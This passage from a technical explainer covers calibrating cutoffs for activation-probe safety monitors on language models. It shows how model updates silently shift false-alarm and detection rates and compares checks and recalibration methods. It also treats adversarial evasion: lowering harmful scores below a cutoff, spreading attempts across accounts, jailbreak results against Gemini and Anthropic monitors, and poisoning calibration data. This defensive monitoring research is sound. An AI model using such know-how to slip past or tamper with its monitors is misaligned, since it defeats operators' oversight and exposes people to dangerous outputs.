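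The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. In the table, a "base" model is trained only to continue text, while a "chat" model is also trained to follow instructions. Detection rates differ between rows partly because the cases use two sets of prompts.

| Update | False-alarm rate multiplied by | Detection rate | AUROC |
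|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first chat stage | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, first to second chat stage | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
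| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 is the average of each split's ratio, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages.) On a million benign requests, the monitor would raise about 151,000 false alarms instead of about 10,000. If the scores followed a bell curve, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would produce this rise.

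Detection rose in all ten cases where false alarms at least doubled. The probes could distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones about as well as before, but the frozen cutoff was now at a much more lenient point on the ROC curve.

The last row shows a more dangerous change. The false-alarm rate and the detection rate both fell by about as much as they would after a downward shift of one standard deviation. An operator would see fewer alarms and complaints and might think the monitor had improved, even though it caught half as many harmful prompts.

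An update can also affect some benign prompts much more than others. Shire and Kim tested the probes on XSTest, a public test set that includes 250 safe prompts with alarming words. After Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-alarm rate on the usual benign prompts rose by 17%, but the probe flagged the XSTest prompts 2.2 times as often. An operator who measures only the average rate would miss most of the increase for people who ask honest questions about sensitive subjects.

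Some of the smaller changes would be hard for an operator to notice, because a cutoff based on 1,000 benign prompts already gives a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7% when the target is 1%. Shire and Kim therefore also tested whether each frozen cutoff missed its target by clearly more than it had before the update. Of the seven updates they tested this way, it did after two at the 1% target and after six at the 5% target. Sampling error is smaller at 5%, but they found that this doesn't fully explain the difference.

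### When is a probe stale?

Engineers could check a probe after an update by measuring its AUROC again. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, uses two failure criteria. A probe meets the first if its AUROC has dropped by at least 0.05, and the second if it is now below 0.70. Duan applies both only to probes that started at 0.75 or higher. None of Shire and Kim's 18 cases meets either criterion, even the one in which detection fell by half.

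The two approaches give different results because they measure different kinds of damage. For example, one update might raise every score from a probe with a d′ of 2 by half a standard deviation, while another might lower only the scores of harmful inputs by the same amount.

| Update | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.92 | 3.4% | 57% |
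| Only harmful scores fall by 0.5 | 0.86 | 1% | 20% |

Duan's criteria would detect only the update that lowers scores on harmful prompts, while a count of false alarms would detect only the one that raises all scores. To detect both, an operator has to test benign and harmful prompts at the cutoff the monitor uses.

The AUROC criteria are also rather lenient for a strict monitor. If the scores follow bell curves, a drop in AUROC from 0.92 to just above 0.87 doesn't count as staleness, but it lowers the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate from 37% to about 23%, even with a new cutoff.

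Updates can harm the ranking. Duan trained four kinds of probe on two open models and tested them after 12 kinds of update, which gave 2,520 combinations counting different layers and training samples. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small addition to the model's weights. QLoRA does the same on a quantized model.

| Update | AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
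|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to preserve the model's outputs, which may be why it left the probes' inputs nearly unchanged. How much a probe degraded also depended on what it detects. AUROC dropped by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of a probe for personal information, compared with 8% for a probe that distinguishes safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest.

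Duan also measured detection at a fixed 1% false-alarm rate, which ranks the probes differently by how much they degraded. For the personal-information probe, the median AUROC fell by 0.089 and the median detection rate by 7 percentage points. For a probe that detects high-stakes requests, the AUROC fell by only 0.014 but detection fell by 12 points. These detection figures are rough because most of the test sets had only about 150 benign prompts, of which 1% is one or two prompts.

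Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a model with LoRA and found a median drop in AUROC of about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's tests. The two studies used different models, prompts, training data and amounts of training, and nobody has worked out which of these differences explains the gap.

### Explaining the change with shift and spread

Shire and Kim tested how much of the change in false alarms comes from the two effects in the formula above. They took the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update (μ₀ and σ₀) and after it (μ₁ and σ₁). They then moved and stretched each old score x to match:

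new score = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

The model estimates the false-alarm rate as the share of these new scores above the frozen cutoff. This estimate keeps the shape of the original distribution, including any heavy tail, so it doesn't assume a bell curve.

Before scoring the second group of nine updates, they predicted that this model would explain the change to within a factor of 1.5 at least 80% of the time. It did so in 90% of 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73% for a model that used only the shift. Many of these combinations were easy to predict because they had barely changed. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model came within that factor in 77% and the shift-only model in 41%. Updates therefore change the spread of scores enough that an operator can't just correct for the mean.

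The model explains a change that has already happened. It doesn't forecast one, because it needs the mean and standard deviation after the update.

### A check that needs no new labels

An operator who has kept the benign prompts used to set the original cutoff can run them through the updated model and compare the new scores with the old ones. Shire and Kim turned this into a check that uses a bell curve to estimate the false-alarm rate before and after the update. It raises a warning if the rate has at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

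Suppose that before an update, the stored prompts have a mean score of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the cutoff is −0.5. The cutoff is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an estimated false-alarm rate of 1%. After the update, the mean is −3.4 and the standard deviation is 1.8. The cutoff is now 1.61 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated rate rises to 5.4% and the check raises a warning.

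Shire and Kim compared this check with three others on 156 combinations of update and layer. "Damaged" means that the false-alarm rate on separate test prompts at least doubled or at least halved.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, using Duan's two criteria | 2% | 100% |
| Estimate from mean and spread | 92% | 90% |
| Count of stored prompts above the cutoff | 94% | 89% |
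| Statistical test for any change in benign scores | 97% | 54% |

The general test raises so many unnecessary warnings because it reacts to any change in the scores, including changes that don't affect the few near the cutoff. Counting the stored prompts above the cutoff works about as well as the estimate and is easier to explain. With only 200 stored prompts, though, the estimate was better at telling damaged cases from undamaged ones, probably because only about two prompts should exceed a 1% cutoff, while all 200 contribute to the mean and standard deviation.

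Checks that use only benign prompts cannot detect an update that lowers scores only on harmful prompts, so the operator also has to test the monitor on known attacks.

### Re-setting the cutoff

The operator can correct the cutoff by rescoring the stored prompts with the updated model and using the score that 1% of them exceed as the new cutoff. In the nine cases of the first group, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The operator has to keep the prompts themselves, because their old scores are no use after the update. The prompts must also resemble current benign traffic and be free of tampering.

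The figures of 0.98 and 1.02 are averages over many splits, so a single new cutoff can still miss by a lot. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives an approximate rule for the number of benign cases needed to measure a false-alarm rate p to within a relative error r, with 95% confidence:

n ≈ 4/(r²p)

Measuring a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 benign cases, and a 0.1% rate takes 64,000.

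Re-setting the cutoff doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate. On the Mistral update with the largest rise in false alarms, the frozen cutoff caught 79% of harmful prompts. The new cutoff caught 35%, down from 40% before the update. On the other set of prompts, detection fell from 71% to 63%. In the remaining seven cases, it stayed close to its original level or rose.

When several systems use the same score, each may need a new cutoff after every update. Berlin avoids this by converting scores to a scale on which each value always corresponds to the same false-alarm rate. A value of 0.1 corresponds to 10%, 0.3 to 1% and 0.5 to 0.1%. With each release, engineers refit the conversion to benign scores, so every system can keep its cutoff. On credit-card transactions that weren't used for fitting, the false-alarm rates were within 2.3% of their targets between 10% and 0.1%. At a false-alarm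 rate of 0.1%, the detector caught 83% of the fraud.

Duan tried a different repair, which changes the activations instead of the cutoff. Engineers run unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model, fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the mapped activations. In one set of tests, this repaired all 111 stale combinations, where a repair meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or bringing the AUROC back above 0.70.

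Repairing the ranking doesn't necessarily restore the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on their 18 cases and on nine fine-tuned versions of one model. With a flexible map, the false-alarm rate at the old cutoff was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27. With a map that could only shift, rotate, or reflect the activations, it was off by that much in 13. An operator who uses this repair should therefore check the cutoff afterwards.

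Another option is a probe that depends less on the exact activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed example texts. These angles don't change if an update rotates all activations together. After fine-tuning and quantization, probes on these angles lost less AUROC than standard probes. But a frozen cutoff can fail even when AUROC barely changes, so these probes need the same check at their cutoff.

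### Successor models and other datasets

A probe's ranking can survive large changes in the activations. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models using XSTest, which also includes 200 harmful prompts worded similarly to the safe ones. Tsatsos then ran each probe unchanged on the developer's chat version of its model and on a "distilled" version trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

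The direction from the average safe prompt to the average harmful one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. If each group of activations forms a round cloud and the probe's direction is off by an angle θ, the distance between the groups along the probe's direction shrinks to cos θ times its full value. At 30 degrees, cos θ is 0.87, so a d′ of 2 becomes 1.73 and the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.89.

The actual losses were smaller. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88–98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, perhaps because part of the rotation didn't affect the probe's direction. Harmful and safe prompts were also slightly easier to separate in the successors, which made up for some of the loss. Overall, the AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

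The cutoffs were less reliable. Tsatsos tested the probes on new prompts at their default cutoff, an estimated 0.5 probability of harm. On the base models, the probes flagged 59–81% of toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful, such as questions a user might ask a general chatbot about a sensitive subject. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38–68% of these harmful-sounding prompts. The AUROC for separating toxic prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful changed by at most 0.042, so much of this increase probably comes from scores moving past a fixed cutoff.

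Tsatsos also set a cutoff that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts. On the same base models, it caught only 19–34% of the new toxic prompts. The probes were trained on XSTest, so its harmful prompts may have scored unusually high, which would exaggerate the gap. Still, an operator who uses a convenient public dataset to reset the cutoff after an update could easily end up with another badly placed one.

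### Which updates move the cutoff?

In Shire and Kim's first group of cases, mostly base models that became chat models, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine. In the second group, mostly updates between chat models, the rate doubled in two of nine and fell sharply in one. Turning a base model into a chat model may cause most of the increase in false alarms, but these results don't establish that.

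The comparison can't establish that, because the groups also differ in prompt format. In the first group, even the chat models received plain text, without the special markers that normally surround a user's message. In the second group, each chat model received prompts in its normal format. The format therefore changed along with the weights in three of the second group's updates, including both that doubled the false-alarm rate.

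The choice of tokens matters too. The probes in the second group averaged activations over the user's message. When Shire and Kim used only the last position before the model's reply, none of the nine false-alarm rates doubled and three fell by at least half. They also chose new layers for this test, so token position may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that an update can make one probe too strict and another too lenient.

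The second group is probably the better guide for an operator who already runs a chat model, since the next version will usually be a chat model too. Shire and Kim also chose that group by a rule they fixed before seeing its results. Three changes in nine updates are enough to justify a check after each update, but too few to estimate how often a frozen cutoff fails in general.

Their fine-tuning experiments allow a cleaner comparison because each started from the same Mistral model. Training on general instructions for 25 steps raised the false-alarm rate to at most 1.6 times its target at any layer. The same amount of training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for teaching models to be safe, raised it to 21 times the target at the worst layer. Longer training didn't make the problem worse.

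The safety training seems to have moved benign prompts towards the side of the probe that indicates harm. If this is common, an update that makes the model safer could also make its monitor raise far more false alarms. But Shire and Kim trained only one model for each combination of dataset and length, so another training run might give different results.

All the models in the study were open and had at most 9 billion parameters, so much larger models may behave differently. But the results don't depend entirely on linear probes. When a small neural network replaced the linear probe in the first group, false alarms doubled in seven of nine cases instead of eight.

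A company that retrains its probe for every release has to set a new cutoff anyway. A frozen cutoff is more likely to cause problems when one team maintains the monitor and another updates the model, because the first team may not know that the model has changed.

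## What happens when someone tries to stay below the cutoff?

New inputs and model updates can move scores across a cutoff by accident. People who want dangerous help may also try to lower their requests' scores on purpose. A hard cutoff makes this easier because a request only has to score below the line, even if it doesn't look benign.

Suppose a probe has a d′ of 3 and a cutoff that gives a 1% false-alarm rate. The average benign request scores 0, the average harmful one scores 3, and the cutoff is 2.33. The average harmful request's score would have to drop by 3 standard deviations to match the average benign score, but a drop of 0.67 is enough to avoid an alarm. The table shows the detection rate at three false-alarm rates if every harmful score falls by the same amount.

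| Harmful scores | AUROC | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.98 | 46% | 75% | 96% |
| Lowered by 1 standard deviation | 0.92 | 14% | 37% | 76% |
| Lowered by 2 standard deviations | 0.76 | 2% | 9% | 39% |

Lowering the scores of harmful requests reduces detection most when the cutoff is strict. A drop of one standard deviation removes about 70% of detections at a 0.1% false positive rate, but only 20% at a 10% rate. After a drop of two standard deviations, a harmful request still outscores a benign one 76% of the time, so the score remains useful evidence, but a strict cutoff discards nearly all of it.

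Researchers have evaded activation monitors by optimising inputs and by training models to avoid detection, so an operator should plan for the monitor to miss some cases.

### Repeated attempts

If a monitor catches 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of twenty is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The same twenty attempts would raise about 19 alarms. If the operator only blocks each flagged request, those alarms don't help with the next attempt. If the operator suspends an account after its third alarm, the chance that a request gets through before the suspension is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%.

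Counting alarms also helps when single requests often slip through. Suppose the operator flags any account with at least three alarms in twenty requests, again assuming independence:

| Who sends the requests | Each request flagged | Account flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, scores unchanged | 75% | over 99.9% |
| Attacker, scores lowered by 1 | 37% | 99% |
| Attacker, scores lowered by 2 | 9% | 28% |
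| Ordinary user | 1% | 0.1% |
| User with honest security questions | 6.7% | 15% |

Requiring more than one alarm to flag an account catches 28% of the best-disguised attackers. If a single alarm were enough, keeping the flag rate for ordinary users at 0.1% would require a cutoff so strict that it would catch only about 4% of those attackers.

The last row shows the main objection to this rule. It uses the rate at which Gemini's selected probe flags benign security questions, and at that rate about one in seven security engineers would look like an attacker. A count of alarms is therefore a better reason to examine an account than to close it. Attempts also aren't independent, since a monitor that misses one version of a request will probably miss similar versions.

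An attacker with several accounts can keep the count on each one low. *Magnet* (2026) argues that monitors should track what a user gets a model to produce over time, because each session can look harmless by itself. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, pooled evidence across accounts. Their system gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group accumulates enough suspicion, a second language model reads its most suspicious requests together. Several moderate scores can therefore trigger a check even if none would cross a cutoff alone.

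The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic with 100 times as many benign conversations as harmful ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, the system caught 65.8% of attacks, while the best cutoff on separate conversations caught 55%. An attack counted as caught if the system refused any of its requests.

Attacks are harder to catch when there is more benign traffic. With ten times as many benign conversations as harmful ones, the system caught 81–87% of attacks at false-alarm rates of 2.4–3.1%. With 100 times as many, it caught 85% at a rate of 4.3%. Real traffic may contain thousands of benign conversations for each harmful one, so the benefit there could be much smaller.

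Six people then attacked successive versions of the system for two months, using 1,159 user names. Brown and colleagues found that the system flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, because attackers reused variants of their earlier attempts even after changing accounts. The suspicion scores came from a language model that read the text. An operator could pool probe scores in the same way, but Brown and colleagues didn't test this.

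### Attacks on the Gemini and Anthropic monitors

Kramár and colleagues tested their selected probe on 17,108 prompts made with publicly known jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safety training. It missed 2.4% of them, compared with 8.6% of plain attacks, perhaps because many known jailbreaks look suspicious in themselves. It missed 42% of the 431 prompts that the researchers call adaptive. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the adaptive prompts scored on average about 1.2 standard deviations lower than plain attacks.

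The name "adaptive" is slightly misleading, because a language model wrote each prompt in a single attempt, without learning from earlier failures. An attacker who kept trying might do better. On the other hand, the researchers checked that the adaptive prompts drew harmful replies, but applied the known jailbreaks to every harmful request whether or not they worked. Karne found that monitors do worst on requests the model answers, so this difference could explain part of the gap.

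The stricter cutoff from the researchers' earlier weighting missed 7.7% of known jailbreaks but 70% of adaptive prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text instead of the activations, still missed 21% of the adaptive prompts.

Anthropic reports a very different kind of result for its production system, which combines a probe with a separate classifier to protect the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers, whom the company pays for successful attacks, spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report that the red-teamers found one "high-risk vulnerability", after 30 hours of work. The term refers to a strategy that gets answers to at least six of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found a strategy that worked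 on all eight.

One success in 198,000 attempts looks far better than a miss rate of 42%, but the two figures measure different things:

| | Gemini | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Probe alone | Probe, classifier and the model's own refusals |
| Subject | Hacking | Weapons of mass destruction |
| Attacker | Language model, one attempt per prompt | People working for hours |
| What counts as a failure | One harmful request below the cutoff | One strategy that works on six of eight questions |
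| Divided by | Harmful requests | All attempts, including failed experiments |

The definition of failure alone makes a large difference. If a monitor had a 42% chance of missing each request independently, at least six of eight requests would get past it only about 7% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a probe alone on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. That figure is more comparable to Gemini's 2.4% on known jailbreaks, though the subjects and counting methods still differ.

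A single vulnerability is also weak evidence that the new system is better than the old ones. Anthropic's oldest system in the comparison had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Experts outside the bounty programme also found strategies that worked on all the questions for the system immediately before the production one, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A good result from paid red-teamers therefore doesn't rule out success by more capable attackers.

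Anthropic's method of counting attempts also shows how much an account's history can reveal. To exclude people using their free access for other purposes, the company counted only users whose requests its classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, compared with 0.05% in ordinary traffic.

### Signals with different errors

If an attacker lowers one monitor's score, a second monitor's score may still be high. Suppose two monitors each have a d′ of 3, and the operator averages their scores and sets a cutoff for a 1% false-alarm rate. How much the second monitor helps depends on whether the two monitors' random errors are correlated.

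| | Neither score lowered | One lowered by 2 | Both lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 75% | 9% | – |
| Two monitors, correlation 0.5 | 87% | 49% | 12% |
| Two monitors, uncorrelated | 97% | 69% | 18% |

Probes and text classifiers seem to work well together. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores on jailbreak attempts correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. A weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores also stopped more attacks than either did alone. They chose the weights on the test data, which favours the combination, but equal weights worked almost as well. *Activation Monitoring*, an earlier workshop paper, found no correlation between the errors of probes and text classifiers.

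Anthropic adds that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's output, which may be true of many attacks but isn't guaranteed. The table also shows that a second monitor helps little if the attack lowers both scores. Even if the two scores have a low correlation on stored attacks, a new attack may still lower both. Most of the pairs Karne tested, for example, tended to miss the same requests.

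### Secret and randomised cutoffs

Keeping the cutoff secret makes it harder to aim just below it. But users learn something from every answer or refusal about which side of the cutoff a request fell on, so secrecy works better if the operator also limits feedback.

Kramár and colleagues tested how much feedback helps an automated attacker. They gave a language model up to ten turns on each of 100 harmful requests. After each turn, they told the model whether it had passed the monitor and whether the reply was harmful. The model succeeded less often than it would have by repeating its first turn independently. Limiting attempts would therefore hinder this attacker more than limiting feedback. People may learn more from their failures, so the result doesn't show that feedback is harmless.

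Secrecy can also increase the operator's errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who adjust their behaviour to get a favourable decision. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits it as the first work to show that hiding a classifier can make its decisions less accurate. Some people who deserve to pass would adjust enough to meet a known standard but fall short of one they have to guess. A network engineer who is refused without explanation has a similar problem, because they don't know what to clarify.

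The defender can also choose the cutoff at random. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, modelled a defender who weighs detections against false alarms and an attacker who weighs the benefit of an attack against the penalty for being caught. They found that the defender has to randomise among a small set of cutoffs. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) arrives at a similar defence.

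Suppose an attacker gains 10 from one attack and 6 from a milder one, but loses 8 if detected. A high cutoff catches only the stronger attack, and lowering it enough to catch both raises more false alarms.

| Cutoff | Value of stronger attack | Value of milder attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always high | 10 − 8 = 2 | 6 |
| Always low | 10 − 8 = 2 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| Each half the time | 10 − 8 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

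With the high cutoff, the attacker chooses the milder attack and gains 6. The low cutoff reduces the most the attacker can gain to 2. Choosing between the cutoffs at random also limits the gain to 2, but causes only half as many additional false alarms.

The argument depends on detection harming the attacker. Dritsoula and colleagues assume that a detected attacker loses future opportunities but keeps the benefit of the attack. This fits a monitor that reviews conversations afterwards better than one that blocks answers. If attackers can freely open new accounts, they can keep trying until the cutoff happens to be high. With even odds on each try, they would succeed at least once in five tries about 97% of the time. Kramár and colleagues prefer fixed rules for this reason. An operator could instead draw a random cutoff once for each account and keep it, so that repeating a request from the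 same account would gain nothing, but this still relies on new accounts being hard to get.

### Protecting the data behind the cutoff

Tampering with a small share of the data used to recalibrate a cutoff can make the cutoff ineffective. In tests by Shire and Kim, altering 1% of 1,000 stored prompts left the monitor flagging at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The operator should therefore restrict who can change the stored prompts.

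Live traffic is a riskier source for setting the cutoff, because anyone who uses the service contributes to it. Shire and Kim tested a method that re-sets the cutoff from unlabelled traffic. When the harmful share of that traffic rose from 1% to 5% after an update, the detection rate was 21–32%, compared with 35–72% for cutoffs re-set on untampered benign prompts. An attacker could cause such a change by sending enough requests, without access to the operator's files.

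Testing each new cutoff on known harmful prompts would immediately reveal a large loss of detection. Shire and Kim also tried this test on model updates they had deliberately altered to hide one category of harm, some of which passed both the AUROC check and the check on benign scores. They used 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category, kept out of both the attack and the main test. In the stronger version of the attack, the test caught all eight updates that reduced detection of the hidden category by at least ten percentage points even with a new cutoff.

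This is encouraging, but the researchers designed the check after seeing the attack's results, and no attacker tried to get around it. They set its warning level so that unaltered updates would cause no false alarms, so the lack of false alarms isn't extra evidence that it works. The prompts protect only the categories they cover, and only while they stay private. They were better at detecting a loss than at estimating its size, which they got within a factor of 1.5 in only five of nine cases.

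## When is it better not to cut, or to cut more than once?

A monitor must eventually let an answer through or stop it. Until then, it can keep its score as a number, add it to other scores, wait for more of the conversation, or run a better check that takes more resources. Each of these options delays the cut or replaces it with several cuts.

### What an early cut discards

Medical researchers often turn measurements such as blood pressure into "high" and "low" before analysing them. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) reports that splitting a measurement at its median weakens a study as much as throwing away a third of the data. Splitting treats all patients on the same side of the cut as identical, even if their measurements are far apart, and exaggerates the difference between patients just above and just below it. In one study of liver disease,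 a model that used the exact level of bilirubin in the blood explained 31% more of the variability than a model that split it at the median.

Strict cutoffs are worse. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* points out that the loss grows as the cut moves away from the mean, and a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate cuts a long way from it. Suppose an operator wants to know how scores relate to something else, such as how long an account has existed. If scores follow a bell curve and the relation is weak and linear, an alarm that flags a share p of cases keeps this fraction of the information:

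φ(c)² / (p(1 − p))

Here φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff. "Information" means the share of the cases the operator would have needed with the exact scores.

| What the log records | Information kept |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 100% |
| Five equal groups | 90% |
| Three equal groups | 79% |
| Above or below the median | 64% |
| Alarm on the top 10% | 34% |
| Alarm on the top 1% | 7% |

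An operator who logs only the alarms at a 1% cutoff would need about fourteen times as many conversations to learn the same thing as one who stores the scores. Storing them takes almost no extra resources, so there is little reason to log only the alarms.

Cutting is sometimes appropriate. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* notes that decisions require categories but statistical analysis doesn't. A doctor, for example, has to either treat a patient or not. The equivalent advice for a monitor is to cut the graded value only when it has to act.

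### Adding scores before cutting

The loss is easiest to see with two monitors. Suppose each has a d′ of 2, their random errors are independent, and the operator allows a false-alarm rate of 1% for the pair. The operator could raise an alarm when either monitor's score passes its cutoff, when both scores do, or when their sum passes a single cutoff. The last column shows the results when the monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.5 instead.

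| Rule | Detection rate, independent errors | Detection rate, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 37% | 37% |
| Alarm if either fires | 49% | 43% |
| Alarm if both fire | 58% | 45% |
| Add the scores, then cut | 69% | 49% |

Under the "either" rule, the two monitors split the allowed false-alarm rate, so each gets about 0.5% and a strict cutoff of 2.57. The "both" rule allows a much lower cutoff of 1.28 for each monitor, because two independent monitors with 10% false-alarm rates both flag the same benign case only 1% of the time. The cutoff for the sum is 3.29.

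Three invented requests show where the rules disagree. The likelihood ratio here is for the pair of scores.

| Scores | Likelihood ratio | Either | Both | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 and 0 | 7 | alarm | – | – |
| 2.5 and 1.0 | 20 | – | – | alarm |
| 1.7 and 1.7 | 16 | – | alarm | alarm |

The "either" rule raises an alarm only on the least suspicious of the three. If the monitors' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. For these two bell curves, a higher sum therefore always means a higher combined ratio, so the Neyman–Pearson rule is to set the threshold on the sum. Once each monitor has reduced its score to yes or no, no later step can recover the difference between scores of 2.5 and 0.

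Correlation shrinks the gain because the second monitor increasingly repeats the first one's mistakes. If r is the correlation, the sum has

d′ = 2 × √(2/(1 + r))

This is 2.83 when the monitors' errors are independent, 2.31 when their correlation is 0.5, and 2.11 when it is 0.8. At 0.8, the pair catches 41%. At a correlation of 1, the second monitor adds nothing.

Adding scores can also make detection worse when one monitor is much weaker. If two independent monitors have d′ values of 3 and 1, the plain sum of their scores has a d′ of 4/√2, or 2.83, which is lower than the stronger monitor's 3. Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate falls from 75% to 69%. Weighting each score by its monitor's d′ raises detection to 80%. This may partly explain why averaging helped only one of Karne's 21 pairs of monitors.

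### Two cutoffs with a band between them

Using the first monitor's score to decide which requests need the second monitor takes less compute than running both on every request. The first monitor clears requests that score below a lower cutoff, raises an alarm for those above an upper cutoff, and escalates the rest to the second monitor.

Such a cascade can make fewer mistakes than either of its parts. Suppose a probe and a language model judge 10,000 requests, and 800 of them fall in the probe's middle band. These numbers are invented:

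| | Requests | Probe's errors | Language model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the band | 9,200 | 92 | 184 |
| Inside the band | 800 | 200 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 292 | 224 |

Using the probe outside the band and the language model inside it gives 92 + 40 = 132 errors. Widening the band would eventually add errors, because the language model would replace the probe on requests that the probe classifies more accurately. The arrangement depends on the language model being accurate on the requests that the probe often misclassifies. If both tend to fail on the same requests, the language model's error rate inside the band will be much higher than its average.

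Kramár and colleagues built a cascade of this kind from a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They set the two cutoffs separately, which works better than the symmetric band they also considered around the probe's usual cutoff, because false alarms and misses have different weights. To find the best pair, they start by sending every request to Flash. They then switch requests back to the probe from the two ends of its scale, each time choosing the end that adds less error per call to Flash it avoids. Early on, this can reduce the error, since the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong.

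On the test data, the selected probe alone had a weighted error of 2.64% and Flash alone had 2.04%. The cascade had a lower error than either, and the researchers report that a probe–Flash cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. They give the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. Sending a random 8% of requests to Flash would have given an error of about 2.59%, so nearly all of the improvement must come from choosing the right requests to send.

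The improvement may not be real, since the error bars are wide and most of the cascades' confidence intervals overlap. Kramár and colleagues also drew the cost–error curves by plotting test-data results for different cutoffs, which slightly favours the cascade. But the saving in cost is much larger than any plausible measurement error. At every cost level, cascades with Flash as the second monitor did better than those with the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro.

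The second check can be an extension of the same probe instead of another model. Oldfield and colleagues extend a linear probe with terms that depend on products of two, three, four and five of the activation's numbers. The monitor computes the ordinary linear score first, and adds the next term only if the result is still uncertain. Suppose it stops when the estimated probability of harm is below 0.1 or above 0.9. A linear score of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.60, so the monitor adds the second term. That raises the score by 1.1 and the probability to 0.82, so it adds the third. The third term raises the score by another 0.9 and the probability to 0.92, and the monitor stops without computing the last two terms.

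On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, this did about as well as computing every term, while using only slightly more parameters per request than the linear probe. But across four models, even the full five-term version improved F1 on the test set by only 0.04 to 1.35 percentage points over the linear probe. The band should surround the cutoff the monitor uses. If a strict monitor has a cutoff of 0.99, a request scoring 0.95 is one of those most worth checking further, but a band centred on 0.5 would exclude it.

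### How Constitutional Classifiers++ combines its scores

Anthropic's production system uses two cutoffs in a different way. Cunningham and colleagues start with a probe that reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scores each token as the conversation proceeds. A moving average smooths these scores.

The training is designed for this use. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the monitor has to judge an unfinished one. Two exchanges might share the same harmless opening before only one turns to nerve agents. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 0.5 throughout that opening, because half of the exchanges that begin that way are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens and give the highest averages most of the weight in training. The probe can then score the opening as harmless without a penalty. The training heavily penalizes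 a confident spike in a harmless exchange, which makes sense when a single alarm can end the answer.

If the smoothed score passes a lenient first cutoff, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The system then computes

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

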